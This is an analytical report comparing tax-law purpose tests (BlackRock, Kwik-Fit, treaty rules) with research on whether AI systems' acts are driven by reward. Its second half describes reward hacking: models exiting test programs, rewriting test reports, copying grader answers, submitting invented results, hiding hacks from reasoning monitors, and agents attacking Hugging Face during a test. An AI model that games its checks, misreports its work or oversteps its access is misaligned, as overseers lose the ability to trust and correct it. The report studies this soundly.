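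## What follows when an act has both a permitted and a forbidden main purpose?

A one-of-the-main-purposes test catches many acts that also had a permitted main purpose. The law can then deny the whole advantage or only the part attributable to the forbidden purpose. Tax treaties deny the whole advantage by default. The British rule on company loans allows the deduction to be divided between the purposes, but companies have often lost their entire deduction under it too.

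### Losing the whole treaty benefit

Unless the object-and-purpose exception applies, a country that finds a forbidden principal purpose refuses the treaty benefit outright, however strong the commercial purposes were.

In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness in the Canadian Parliament discussed investors who hold Canadian shares through a Luxembourg company. If one of their principal purposes in using Luxembourg was to get its treaty benefits, Canada withholds its full 25 per cent from the dividends. Had they invested directly, a treaty between Canada and their own country might have reduced the rate to 5 or 15 per cent. On dividends of $1 million, an investor entitled to the 15 per cent rate would have owed $150,000 by investing directly, but owes $250,000 through the Luxembourg company. The extra $100,000 works like a penalty, but unlike the French surcharges, it depends on which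 other treaty the investor could have used.

Article 7(4) of the Multilateral Instrument allows a person who was refused a treaty benefit to request relief, but only if both countries have chosen to apply it to their treaty. A senior tax authority in the country that refused the benefit considers what the person would have received without the arrangement and grants that, whether it is the original benefit or a different one. Before rejecting a request from a resident of the other country, the authority must consult its counterpart there.

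In the Canadian example, the witness thought it would be reasonable to apply the 5 or 15 per cent rate. This is a generous reading, because the text concerns what the *same person* would have received, and the Luxembourg company might have received no dividends without the arrangement.

The relief does not divide the tax benefit between the permitted and forbidden purposes. In the OECD's example of a bank that buys the right to three years of dividends, the parent company would have faced a 25 per cent tax on the dividends if it had kept that right. The relief therefore has no lower rate to restore, even if raising money was the parent's stronger purpose.

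### Dividing the interest

BlackRock lost under section 441 of the Corporation Tax Act 2009, which instead apportions the deductions. If a loan has an unallowable purpose, the company loses "so much of" each deduction as is attributable to that purpose "on a just and reasonable apportionment". The Court of Appeal held in *BlackRock* that this apportionment is an objective exercise once the tribunal has found the company's purposes. Parliament did not prescribe a method, and the tribunal can consider all the relevant circumstances, but it must divide the interest between the purposes it has already found.

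The tax authority, HMRC, says in *CFM38150* that it first looks for interest that it can separate. Suppose a company decides to borrow £4 million for commercial reasons, and one director persuades the others to borrow another £1 million purely for that director's personal benefit. HMRC would normally disallow only the interest on the extra £1 million.

In *Kwik-Fit*, the case about old losses trapped in one subsidiary, the separable part was the interest rate increase. Another company in the group already owed that subsidiary £160,226,000 at 0.74 per cent. The group raised the rate to 5 percentage points above LIBOR, a benchmark for lending between banks, which increased the annual interest from about £1.2 million to at least £8 million.

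The first tribunal found that the loan still served its original commercial purpose, but that the company had accepted the higher rate only to save tax. It therefore disallowed the increase and let the company deduct interest at the old rate. HMRC took the same view of this loan, but wanted to disallow *all* the interest on other old loans that the group had transferred to the subsidiary. The first tribunal again disallowed only the increase, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Kwik-Fit Group Limited and others v HMRC*. Lady Justice Falk (2024), in *Kwik-Fit Group Limited & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, found no legal error in this.

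So the borrowers lost the deduction for only part of the interest on their older loans. Two companies with new loans, of £16 million and £19 million, could not deduct any of the interest on them because they had no commercial purpose of their own in borrowing.

HMRC also stopped disallowing interest once the old losses ran out. After that, the subsidiary would owe tax on the interest it received, so the borrowers' deductions would no longer save the group any tax overall. Pump Court Tax Chat, a podcast by tax barristers, describes this cap as the attribution rule "in its safeguarding role".

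### Interest that cannot be separated

Slaughter and May's *Tax and the City Review* (2024) contrasts *Kwik-Fit*, where the court saw a basis for dividing the interest, with *BlackRock*, where it saw none. HMRC thinks all the litigated cases can be described as allowing all or none of each separable amount. Even in *Kwik-Fit*, the tribunal allowed all the old interest and none of the increase.

*Oxford Instruments* (2019) shows how much can depend on one finding of fact. The Oxford Instruments group refinanced its American companies in eight steps. The first seven achieved the group's American aims but would have left it with taxable income in Britain, as Tax Journal's *Loan relationships* explains. In the eighth, a new British company issued a $140 million promissory note in return for preference shares, and the interest on the note produced deductions to set against that income. According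 to Pinsent Masons' *HMRC wins unallowable purpose case*, the dividends on the shares exceeded the interest by about 2.6 per cent a year, which is roughly $3.6 million on a note of that size.

Judge Beare found that the British company's only purpose was to save tax, so it lost the whole deduction. If the profit was a purpose, he thought, it was merely a "stopping point" on the way to the tax saving, and the result would be the same. But he added that if the profit or the American aims had been among the company's main purposes in their own right, none of the interest would have been disallowed. The Upper Tribunal (2022), discussing this approach in *BlackRock*, explained that on Beare's view, no interest is attributed to the tax purpose if the company can show that it would have incurred the same interest without that purpose.

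The first tribunal in *BlackRock* followed Beare. It attributed all the interest to the commercial purpose because it accepted that the company would have borrowed even without the tax advantage.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this and disallowed all the interest. The Court of Appeal agreed. It accepted that there was a commercial main purpose but saw "no principled basis" for attributing any particular share of the interest to that purpose.

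BlackRock's lawyers had proposed two formulas as a fallback. Suppose a company expects to pay £100 in interest, receive £160 in dividends and save £20 in tax. The first formula compares the tax saving with the £60 profit. The tax saving is a quarter of the £80 total gain, so the company loses a quarter of its £100 interest deduction, or £25.

The second formula disallows only the interest that the company originally expected to be deductible. BlackRock had expected a separate cap on British interest deductions to deny it much of the relief, but after further work in 2013 and 2014 HMRC agreed that the cap would not. If the invented company had expected to deduct only £30 of its £100 and then found it could deduct it all, it would, oddly, lose the £30 of relief it had planned for and keep the £70 it had not expected.

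The Court of Appeal rejected both formulas. Nobody had put them to the first tribunal, and both depended on what the company had expected, whereas the division is supposed to be objective. The second reason is less convincing, because people act for what they expect to gain. Without those expectations, a tribunal has little basis for comparing the weight of two purposes. The court did accept that dividing interest according to economic advantage might be appropriate in other cases.

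HMRC expects such comparisons to be difficult, but rejects the simpler method of counting purposes. If a loan has one tax purpose and two commercial ones, that is not a reason to disallow a third of the interest.

### Without the tax benefit from when?

Both sides in *BlackRock* accepted that the Court of Appeal could use a but-for test, under which interest is attributed to the tax purpose if the company would not have incurred it without that purpose. They disagreed about which hypothetical events to compare with the real ones.

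The first tribunal imagined that the tax relief disappeared just before the acquisition was due to complete. The loans would still have gone ahead, because it was too late to change the structure, so the tribunal disallowed none of the relief. The Upper Tribunal instead imagined that the relief had never existed. BlackRock would then have had no reason to create the British company, and there would have been no loans, so the Upper Tribunal disallowed all of it.

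The Court of Appeal preferred the second comparison. It objected to the first because the tax rules had not in fact changed at the last moment, but the relief had not been missing from the start either, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Upper Tribunal gave the better reason that the comparison should show why the company was in the transaction at all. A comparison made on the last day mainly shows how hard it would have been to stop, and would benefit groups that delay board approval until it is too late to change anything.

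Going back to the start does not settle what to remove. In *JTI*, the planners expected the British company's $550 million of loan notes to save $6.325 million a year in British tax. By the time of the dispute, the company had claimed deductions for just over £40 million of interest, and about £9 million of tax was at stake. It argued that it would not have borrowed without the acquisition, so all the interest was attributable to the acquisition.

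That was true, but there would have been no loan notes without the tax scheme either. In *JTI Acquisition Company (2011) Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*, Lord Justice Newey (2024) held that no division was necessary because the company had no commercial purpose in borrowing. He would have disallowed everything even if it had had one, because the group had "bolted on" the scheme to a purchase it was already committed to.

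He relied on *Fidex* (2016), in which a company held bonds for two commercial purposes and one tax purpose. A tax scheme removed the bonds from its accounts and so created a deductible loss. The court was willing to assume that the company would have held the bonds anyway, but it attributed the whole loss to the tax purpose because there would have been no loss to deduct without the scheme.

Newey's comparison fits the statute, which requires the tribunal to find the part attributable to the forbidden purpose. But if an act needed both purposes, the comparison attributes all of it to the forbidden one. If either purpose would have been enough alone, the comparison attributes none of it to the forbidden purpose, because removing that purpose changes nothing. HMRC warns that the but-for test does not settle such cases.

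The warehouse reorganisation, which costs 5 units, shows how far the methods can differ. The table assumes that a main purpose is one important in its own right, and that the law granting the tax gain does not protect it.

| Tax gain / commercial gain | Tax gain lost if the whole advantage goes | Tax gain lost under the but-for test | Tax gain lost if divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
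| 4 / 6 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4 / 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 / 6 | 8 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 / 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test gives opposite results for 4/6 and 4/4, even though the tax gain is the same. It also lets the company keep the largest tax gain in the table. If a tribunal always divided interest in this way, it would in effect replace the one-of-the-main-purposes test with a higher threshold, under which a tax purpose counts only if it was decisive.

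### Does division make a low threshold fairer?

*Kwik-Fit* is the best argument for division. The borrowers needed their older loans for their businesses and had been paying some interest on them before the group thought of the scheme. Disallowing all the interest would have punished them for ordinary borrowing. A low threshold will often catch a commercial transaction with a tax scheme attached, and division lets the tribunal disallow the part due to the scheme and leave the rest.

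Dividing by size is harder to defend, because it can leave the scheme worth doing. In the 4/4 case the company keeps 2 units of its tax gain. Added to the commercial gain of 4, this makes 6, which is more than the cost of 5. The company therefore goes ahead with a reorganisation it would not have carried out without the tax saving. Under the treaty approach it would keep only the commercial gain of 4 and would have no reason to go ahead.

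Division also makes the outcome depend on what a court does when the evidence doesn't show how to divide the amount. HMRC's manual describes *Iliffe* (2012), in which a tribunal found that loans had both a commercial purpose and a main tax avoidance purpose. It had no evidence for attributing any of the interest to the tax purpose, so it disallowed nothing. In *BlackRock*, the court could not identify any amount that belonged to the commercial purpose, so it disallowed everything. The two cases differed in their starting point as well as their facts. In *Oxford Instruments*, Judge Beare was inclined to think that the taxpayer has the burden of proof, which would make the result in *Iliffe* difficult to justify.

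Division also does not necessarily put the taxpayer back where it would have been without the scheme. The Kwik-Fit group complained of a "double-hit", because it had used up its old losses and was also refused the deductions that were supposed to make this worthwhile. The Upper Tribunal rejected the complaint. Oxford Instruments similarly lost its British deductions but still had the British income they were meant to cancel. Relief like that in article 7(4) would address this more directly, because the authority has to consider what would have happened without the arrangement.

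Division therefore makes a low threshold fairer mainly where the tax purpose added something identifiable, such as a higher rate or a larger loan. It offers much less protection to a company like BlackRock's British borrower, which had a real commercial purpose but would not have existed without the tax plan.

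## Can one tell how far an AI system's act was driven by its reward?

In *BlackRock*, the judges could only imagine whether the British company would have borrowed without the tax relief. Researchers studying an AI system can often test that kind of question by giving the system the same task a hundred times, changing the reward for half of the runs, and counting how often the behaviour changes. Such experiments show fairly well whether the reward affects how often a system cheats, but they show much less about how the reward compared with the system's other motives on one occasion.

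Most of this research concerns language models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that runs tests.

### Outcome, knowledge or motive

"Specification gaming" is one of the older names for reward exploitation. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, restates the 2020 definition by Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Skalse and colleagues formalised a related idea in 2022. As *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises it, a score is "unhackable" if raising the expected score can never lower the expected value of what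 the designers want. If padding would raise a system's average score from 6 to 8 while lowering the usefulness of its answers from 7 to 5, the score is hackable even if the system never pads an answer, because the definition describes the score and not the system's conduct.

Recent definitions classify conduct mostly by its outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as discovering an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward", whether through a badly designed score or a bug in the environment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. "Unintended" here refers to what people wanted from the system, not to the system's own aims.

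Experimenters need criteria that a program can apply. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) counts a piece of code as a hack if it contains a known trick, passes the grader's tests and fails a stricter check. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) defines a hack as work that scores at least 80 per cent on a flawed set of tests and less than 10 per cent on a complete one. These percentages are thresholds for how bad the work is, not for how strong the motive was.

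Even outcome-based definitions can disagree. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's model o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers. It found a file belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it. The identifiers were correct, but Thaman still recorded an exploit, because his benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately. Under a criterion like Hu and colleagues', a correct answer could not be a hack.

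An outcome can also give the wrong impression of why a system acted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, placed language models in small grid worlds with a hidden safety score. One model did extremely well on a test of whether it would resist interruption because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an object to collect and walked into it.

Some researchers therefore look at what the system knew. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites earlier work by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and over 30 per cent on another. The models showed awareness that users did not want this. *Model Incrimination* describes a procedure for finding out whether a worrying act came from malign intent. One of its case studies is about whether a model believed it was going against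 the user's wishes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives the definition closest to motive: reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI's shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), explains that neither reward-seeking nor exploitation implies the other. A model may have a fixed habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward, while a strongly reward-seeking model may do honest work because its grader rewards it.

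None of these definitions contains a threshold for mixed motives. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, but they do not say what degree would make an act exploitative.

### A meaning that experiments can test

An act is "driven by the reward", in a sense that experiments can test, if changing the reward, or the system's belief about the reward, changes the act. This definition resembles the but-for test and requires no claim about what the system experiences, if anything. The influence need not be conscious, just as the barrister's purpose in *Mallalieu* was not conscious.

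Changing the reward used in training and changing the model's belief about what is rewarded can give different answers about whether the reward drove an act. Training on a flawed reward may leave a model with a habit of padding its answers that persists even when the model has every reason to believe that length no longer counts, much as a child who learned to say thank you for sweets may keep saying it after the sweets stop. A different reward during training would have prevented the habit, but a new belief does not remove it. The reward then drives the padding only in the sense that it explains how the habit began.

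It is also hard to tell how far the reward drove a particular act, because experiments measure frequencies. Suppose a model cheats in 60 out of 100 runs when cheating is rewarded, and in 20 out of 100 when it is not. If the reward never discourages cheating, it accounts for about 40 of the 60 cases, but we cannot tell from these figures which 40.

### Changing the instructions or the price

Hu and colleagues trained four fairly small models on hard programming problems. Three tricks let a model pass the tests without solving the problem: stopping the test program before it recorded any failure, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, or adding a file that rewrites the test report. The prompt described all three and then continued in one of five ways. One version asked the model to use the tricks, another told it that passing was its only goal, and a neutral version gave no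 guidance. The other two forbade the tricks, and one of these added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

The models learned to cheat under all five versions, although the prohibitions delayed the cheating and modestly reduced it. This is good evidence that the reward was a powerful influence, since the cheating grew despite explicit instructions. It is weaker evidence about mixed motives, because the models solved almost none of the problems honestly. Cheating was practically their only way to earn the reward for passing, so the experiment could not show what they would have done with a realistic honest alternative.

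Prohibitions can have more effect on finished models. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 per cent of a set of impossible coding problems when given no special instructions, and on 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 45 to 37.5 per cent. But on impossible tasks that required using a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when the prompt discouraged hacking, at 31.6 per cent instead of 24.

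If a model cheats less when told not to cheat, its motive is still unclear. It may be obeying the user, or it may be pursuing reward and have inferred from the instruction that the grader will penalise cheating.

Instructions can also correct a misunderstanding. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, an agent earns points for stepping on arrows around a race track, and can collect points by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. The prompt did not mention laps. When the researchers told one model to complete them, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. Some of its apparent exploitation had come from not knowing the goal. But another model reached 48 without the hint, so ignorance was not the whole explanation.

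In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking*, Gerson and Aditya had models play a version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent, with 10 points for a win and −1 for a draw or a loss. A model could cheat by tampering with the game, or give up points for a hint that would help it win legitimately. Gerson and Aditya kept the goal fixed and varied the number of points deducted for the hint. In 20 games at each deduction, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated more as the deduction grew. When it reached 11 points, they almost never took the hint, since even a win would have left them with −1. Some weaker models often took it anyway, so they do not seem to have been weighing up the points in the same way.

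The researchers made sure every model read the game's code and lost a practice game first. Otherwise, one model might have cheated more than another only because it had noticed the loophole or realised how strong the opponent was. But the prompt asked for the highest possible score, so a model that wanted points and a model that wanted to do as the user asked would have behaved alike. Gerson and Aditya therefore do not claim to have shown which motive drove the models.

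Two tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closer to separating reward from helpfulness. In one, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers compare how often it leaves out the link for friendly customers and for hostile ones, who would probably give it a low rating. In the other, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. The measure is how much more often it hides a recommendation to replace the email assistant than a recommendation to replace a different assistant. A single missing link or hidden email would prove very little, but the difference is hard to explain by helpfulness alone. (A tactful assistant might still hesitate to ask an angry customer for a rating.)

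### Comparing models with and without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning makes models pursue reward, they should exploit it more after such training than before. Thaman tested 13 models on realistic tasks that they could complete honestly. Two of the models, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, share an architecture and their initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight into reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 per cent. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the program that would check its work, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file and a report with invented results.

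The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, but Thaman warns that the comparison is observational. The two DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, not just in whether it included reinforcement learning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found more exploitation after the additional training in four pairs of models, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others, which is consistent with all of these models having trained on coding problems. However, some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat, so reinforcement learning may have given the models the ability to exploit a reward as well as a stronger tendency to do so.

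How often a model cheats also depends on how hard the honest work is. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, and R1-Zero's cheating rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. None of the 13 models cheated less. A model can thus cheat more because the honest work has become harder, even if it is no more driven by the reward than before.

These comparisons show what a kind of training tends to produce, but not whether a trained model is responding to its grader when it cheats or following a habit that once earned a high score.

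### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues addressed that problem by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy was then given a task that required a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

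The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved during a training run that did not include safety training. Over the run, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. An earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent.

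A separate test used documents about harmless choices of coding style. An ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86.

The invented documents set the grader against another authority because changing one belief at a time had given misleading results. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, and adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow EU law. A helpful model could similarly conclude that users want whatever the grader rewards. That inference fails if the documents say that the grader rewards the opposite of what users want.

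The disadvantage is that the result reflects the difference between two influences, so it identifies the stronger one but not the weight of each. If the influences simply add up, a model that gives the grader a weight of 3 and the leadership a weight of 1 will show the same gap as one that gives them weights of 2 and 0. The researchers also paired the grader with a fictional EU regulation that they expected coding models to care little about, which should give a better idea of the grader's own weight.

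The method also does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. English judges had similar difficulty with a tax saving that was only a means to profit.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning is an incomplete guide to motive. In Thaman's benchmark, 72 per cent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, and the other 28 per cent had none. When the models gave a rationale, they usually presented the shortcut as sensible. R1-Zero, for example, described its invented results as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

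Hu and colleagues show how much this can depend on the prompt. They used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether the reasoning attached to each confirmed hack openly described the trick. The table gives the percentage of hacks for which it did.

| Model | Prompt asked for hacks | Passing was the only goal | No guidance | Prompt forbade hacks | Prompt also called hacks a sign of misalignment |
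|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98 | 99 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 98 | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 90 |

Every percentage concerns code that cheated. A monitor that relied on the models' reasoning would have caught most of Gemma's hacks under every prompt. It would have caught nearly all of the larger Qwen model's hacks under the first two prompts, but almost none under the other three. Under the last prompt, the smaller Qwen model presented 61 per cent of its hacks as legitimate. It still recognised the same tricks as hacks in multiple-choice questions, but tended to describe them as safeguards against hacking when asked about its own code. A model's silence or innocent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the reward played no part.

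Beigi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by questioning models directly. They trained several models on programming tasks with flawed tests. At regular intervals they showed each model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The model saw neither the test results nor any earlier reasoning. The reasoning that the models wrote during their ordinary work omitted 32.7 per cent of the understanding of exploits that these questions revealed.

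In their main experiment, the model's answers about correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about training step 27, its predictions about the tests at step 47, and its explanations of exploits at step 103. Frequent cheating began at about step 164. At step 40, the model defended 82 per cent of a fixed set of hacked solutions as correct. By step 200, it defended 14 per cent and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong. If exploitation is defined to require knowledge, the same code might be an honest mistake early in training and exploitation later.

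But a model can know how to exploit a grader without being motivated to do it. When the researchers replaced the flawed tests with complete ones, the share of hacks fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, while the model's measured understanding of exploits hardly changed. After they brought back the flawed tests, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps. For other copies of the model, they closed two of three loopholes, and the hacks shifted to the one that still earned reward. Over a period of training, the cheating clearly changed with what was rewarded.

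The researchers also suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with these three kinds of understanding. This lowered the rate of hacking by 26 percentage points and hardly affected the model's general coding accuracy, which fell from 61 to 59 per cent. It also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests, and increased ordinary failures. The intervention seems to have weakened the model's ability to work towards its tests, whether honestly or by cheating, so the 26-point drop does not measure a motive to cheat.

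### Several motives at once

Aditya and Gerson ran the clearest experiment on mixed motives, though it does not concern reward. In *Why Did My Model Do That*, they asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. While reading the company's files, the model discovered that the main customer was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs.

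The researchers then removed possible reasons for the warning from the files and the prompt. Without the ethically troubling details, the rate fell to 35 per cent, a drop about three times as large as for any other single reason. Legal risk and the protection of investors also mattered, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several reasons together. The model's explanations cited many motives at once, and the ethical one was not the most frequent, so counting the reasons it gave would have ranked its motives wrongly.

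The effects were also not additive. Moving the customer from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate once several other reasons were gone. The apparent weight of a motive can therefore depend on the order in which one removes the others. Even with unlimited experiments, this makes it hard to say that a motive contributed, for example, 30 per cent to an act. It is also hard to know what each change removed, since deleting ethical details from a file may make the legal risk look smaller too.

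Because nobody can look up a model's true motive, *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between several independent methods. The paper concluded that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort. A shortcut can therefore raise a model's score even when the score is not why the model took it. The paper found no evidence that Kimi K2 Thinking believed it was acting against the user's wishes, but could not rule this out.

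Investigators of a real incident faced the same uncertainty. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

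## How would each threshold classify an AI act with mixed motives?

Several authors have addressed parts of this question, but no published proposal seems to apply the tax thresholds, from sole purpose down to one of the main purposes, to the acts of an AI system. The classification below is therefore original to this report and has no legal authority.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking with a corporation whose lawyers find legal ways to avoid tax, but the comparison covers only the use of loopholes. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's observable goal-directedness as a proxy for intent. They want to trace fault to developers, deployers and users because nobody can sue the system, and doing so does not require ranking the system's motives.

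*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts concepts from criminal law, including oblique intent, which covers the side effects of what someone was aiming at. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) offers a definition that works even when the actor's values are unknown, which would be useful for AI systems. But oblique intent is too broad for a purpose threshold, because an agent that knows its answer will pass a test would obliquely intend the score every time.

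Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, come closest. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. The definition also allows an agent to have several reasons for one act. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she could have only one of these. She intends all three, but not the newsletter the charity also sends her.

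This definition separates intended outcomes from unintended ones without weighing them. Suppose the company's warehouse reorganisation costs 5 units and brings a tax gain of 4 and a commercial gain of 6, for a net gain of 5. The company intends the commercial gain, because it would not reorganise if it could have that gain anyway. It does not intend the tax saving, because it would still reorganise if that saving were guaranteed, even though the saving is two-fifths of the total gain. If the tax gain were 0.5 and the commercial gain 4.8, the company would intend both, because it would need both to cover the cost. The definition can therefore exclude a substantial purpose and include a slight one, which makes it more like a but-for test than a threshold of weight.

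On the question *Burlington* left open, Ward and colleagues take the view that an agent intends anything it brings about as a step towards its goal. A robot that gets beans in order to fetch coffee therefore also intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, a system that seeks a high score only to avoid modification, which Højmark and colleagues call instrumental reward-seeking, still intends the score.

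### A hard-coded delivery price

Suppose the owner of a small shop has ten minutes to quote a delivery price for an order to Norway. She asks a coding agent to finish the function that calculates delivery prices. The agent works out that delivery for this order is 14.90 and writes a function that returns 14.90 for every order. The owner gets the price in time. The agent also passes the test that scores it, because the test checks only the Norwegian order.

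The developer then repeats the task many times, with and without the scoring test and with and without the deadline. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent hard-codes the price.

| | No urgent need | Urgent need |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring test | 5% | 25% |
| Scoring test | 20% | 60% |

The two incentives together raise the rate from 5 to 60 per cent, an increase of 55 percentage points. Removing the scoring test cuts the rate by 35 points, and removing the owner's need cuts it by 40. These cuts add up to 75 points rather than 55 because 20 of the points appear only when both incentives are present, so they are counted in both cuts.

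One way to avoid counting them twice is to add the incentives in both orders and average each one's contribution. If scoring comes first, it adds 15 points and the need then adds 40. If the need comes first, it adds 20 and scoring then adds 35. On average, scoring contributes 25 points (45 per cent of the total) and the need contributes 30 (55 per cent). Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

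Effects can also be measured in odds instead of percentage points. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses odds because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50 to 54. The odds of hard-coding here are 1 to 19 with neither incentive, 1 to 4 with scoring, 1 to 3 with the need and 3 to 2 with both. Scoring multiplies the odds by 4.75 when there is no urgent need and by 4.5 when there is. On this scale the two incentives hardly interact, and their shares are 46 per cent for scoring and 54 per cent for the need. The choice of scale therefore changes how much the motives appear to interact, but not their ranking.

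If the developer chose this task because the agent hard-coded so often in it, the 60 per cent may be partly luck, and the rate would tend to fall in later runs whatever she removed. Removing the scoring test may also change more than the incentive, since it shortens the material the agent reads. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, strategic factors such as threats and goal conflicts predicted unsanctioned behaviour about as well as non-strategic ones, which included irrelevant filler and various instructions. A careful developer would replace the test with an irrelevant file of the same length.

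### The thresholds applied

| Threshold | Does the purpose of passing the test meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sole purpose | No, because the owner's need was far from negligible |
| Essential purpose | No, for the same reason |
| Main purpose, read as the largest share | No, 45 per cent against 55 |
| Main purpose, read as decisive | Probably |
| One of the main purposes | Yes |
| More than incidental | Yes |

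The one-of-the-main-purposes test gives the clearest positive answer of the widely used thresholds. No court has fixed a percentage, but the scoring test raises the rate from 25 to 60 per cent when the owner is in a hurry, an increase that is hard to call incidental.

If "main" means decisive, the result is less certain. Of every 60 hard-coded answers, about 35 would not have been hard-coded without the scoring test, assuming that the test never discourages hard-coding. There is therefore about a 58 per cent chance that scoring was decisive for a hard-coded answer picked at random. The chance that the owner's need was decisive is about 67 per cent. A court that asked only whether each purpose was more likely than not to have been decisive would find that both were.

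The largest-share reading depends on very little evidence. Under the averaging method, the gap between the two contributions always equals the gap between the rates for each incentive alone, which here is 5 points (20 and 25 per cent). With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of that gap is about 6 points, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse the ranking. The developer would need roughly 560 runs of each kind for the gap to be twice its standard error. The one-of-the-main-purposes test gives a more reliable answer. Even if the true rates were 15 and 30 per cent, scoring would still account for more than a third of the increase.

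### One act or many runs

All these figures describe what the agent tends to do, but a legal test applies to a single act. BlackRock's British company borrowed its $4 billion once, and the tribunals had to decide why it did so.

An average can hide large differences between runs. Suppose the agent opens the file containing the scoring test in half of the runs with both incentives, and hard-codes the price in 95 per cent of those runs and 25 per cent of the others. The overall rate is still 60 per cent. But in the runs where the agent never opens the file, it hard-codes the price no more often than it does without a scoring test, so passing the test is apparently no part of its purpose in those runs. In the runs where it does open the file, the test has a much larger influence than the average suggests.

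Judging a single act therefore requires both the rates and a record of that run, such as which files the agent opened and what it tried first. A tribunal uses the background to a board meeting in roughly the same way. The rates show how the agent usually responds to each incentive, and the record helps to show whether this run was typical.

### What did the owner want?

Reward exploitation requires more than a strong wish to pass the test. The object-and-purpose condition also requires the route to defeat what the reward was meant to measure. If the owner wanted one price for one order, and the test fairly checked that she got it, the agent did not exploit the reward, even if scoring accounted for all 55 points. The agent would be like the shareholder who buys an extra 1 per cent of a company purely to get a treaty rate and is entitled to that rate.

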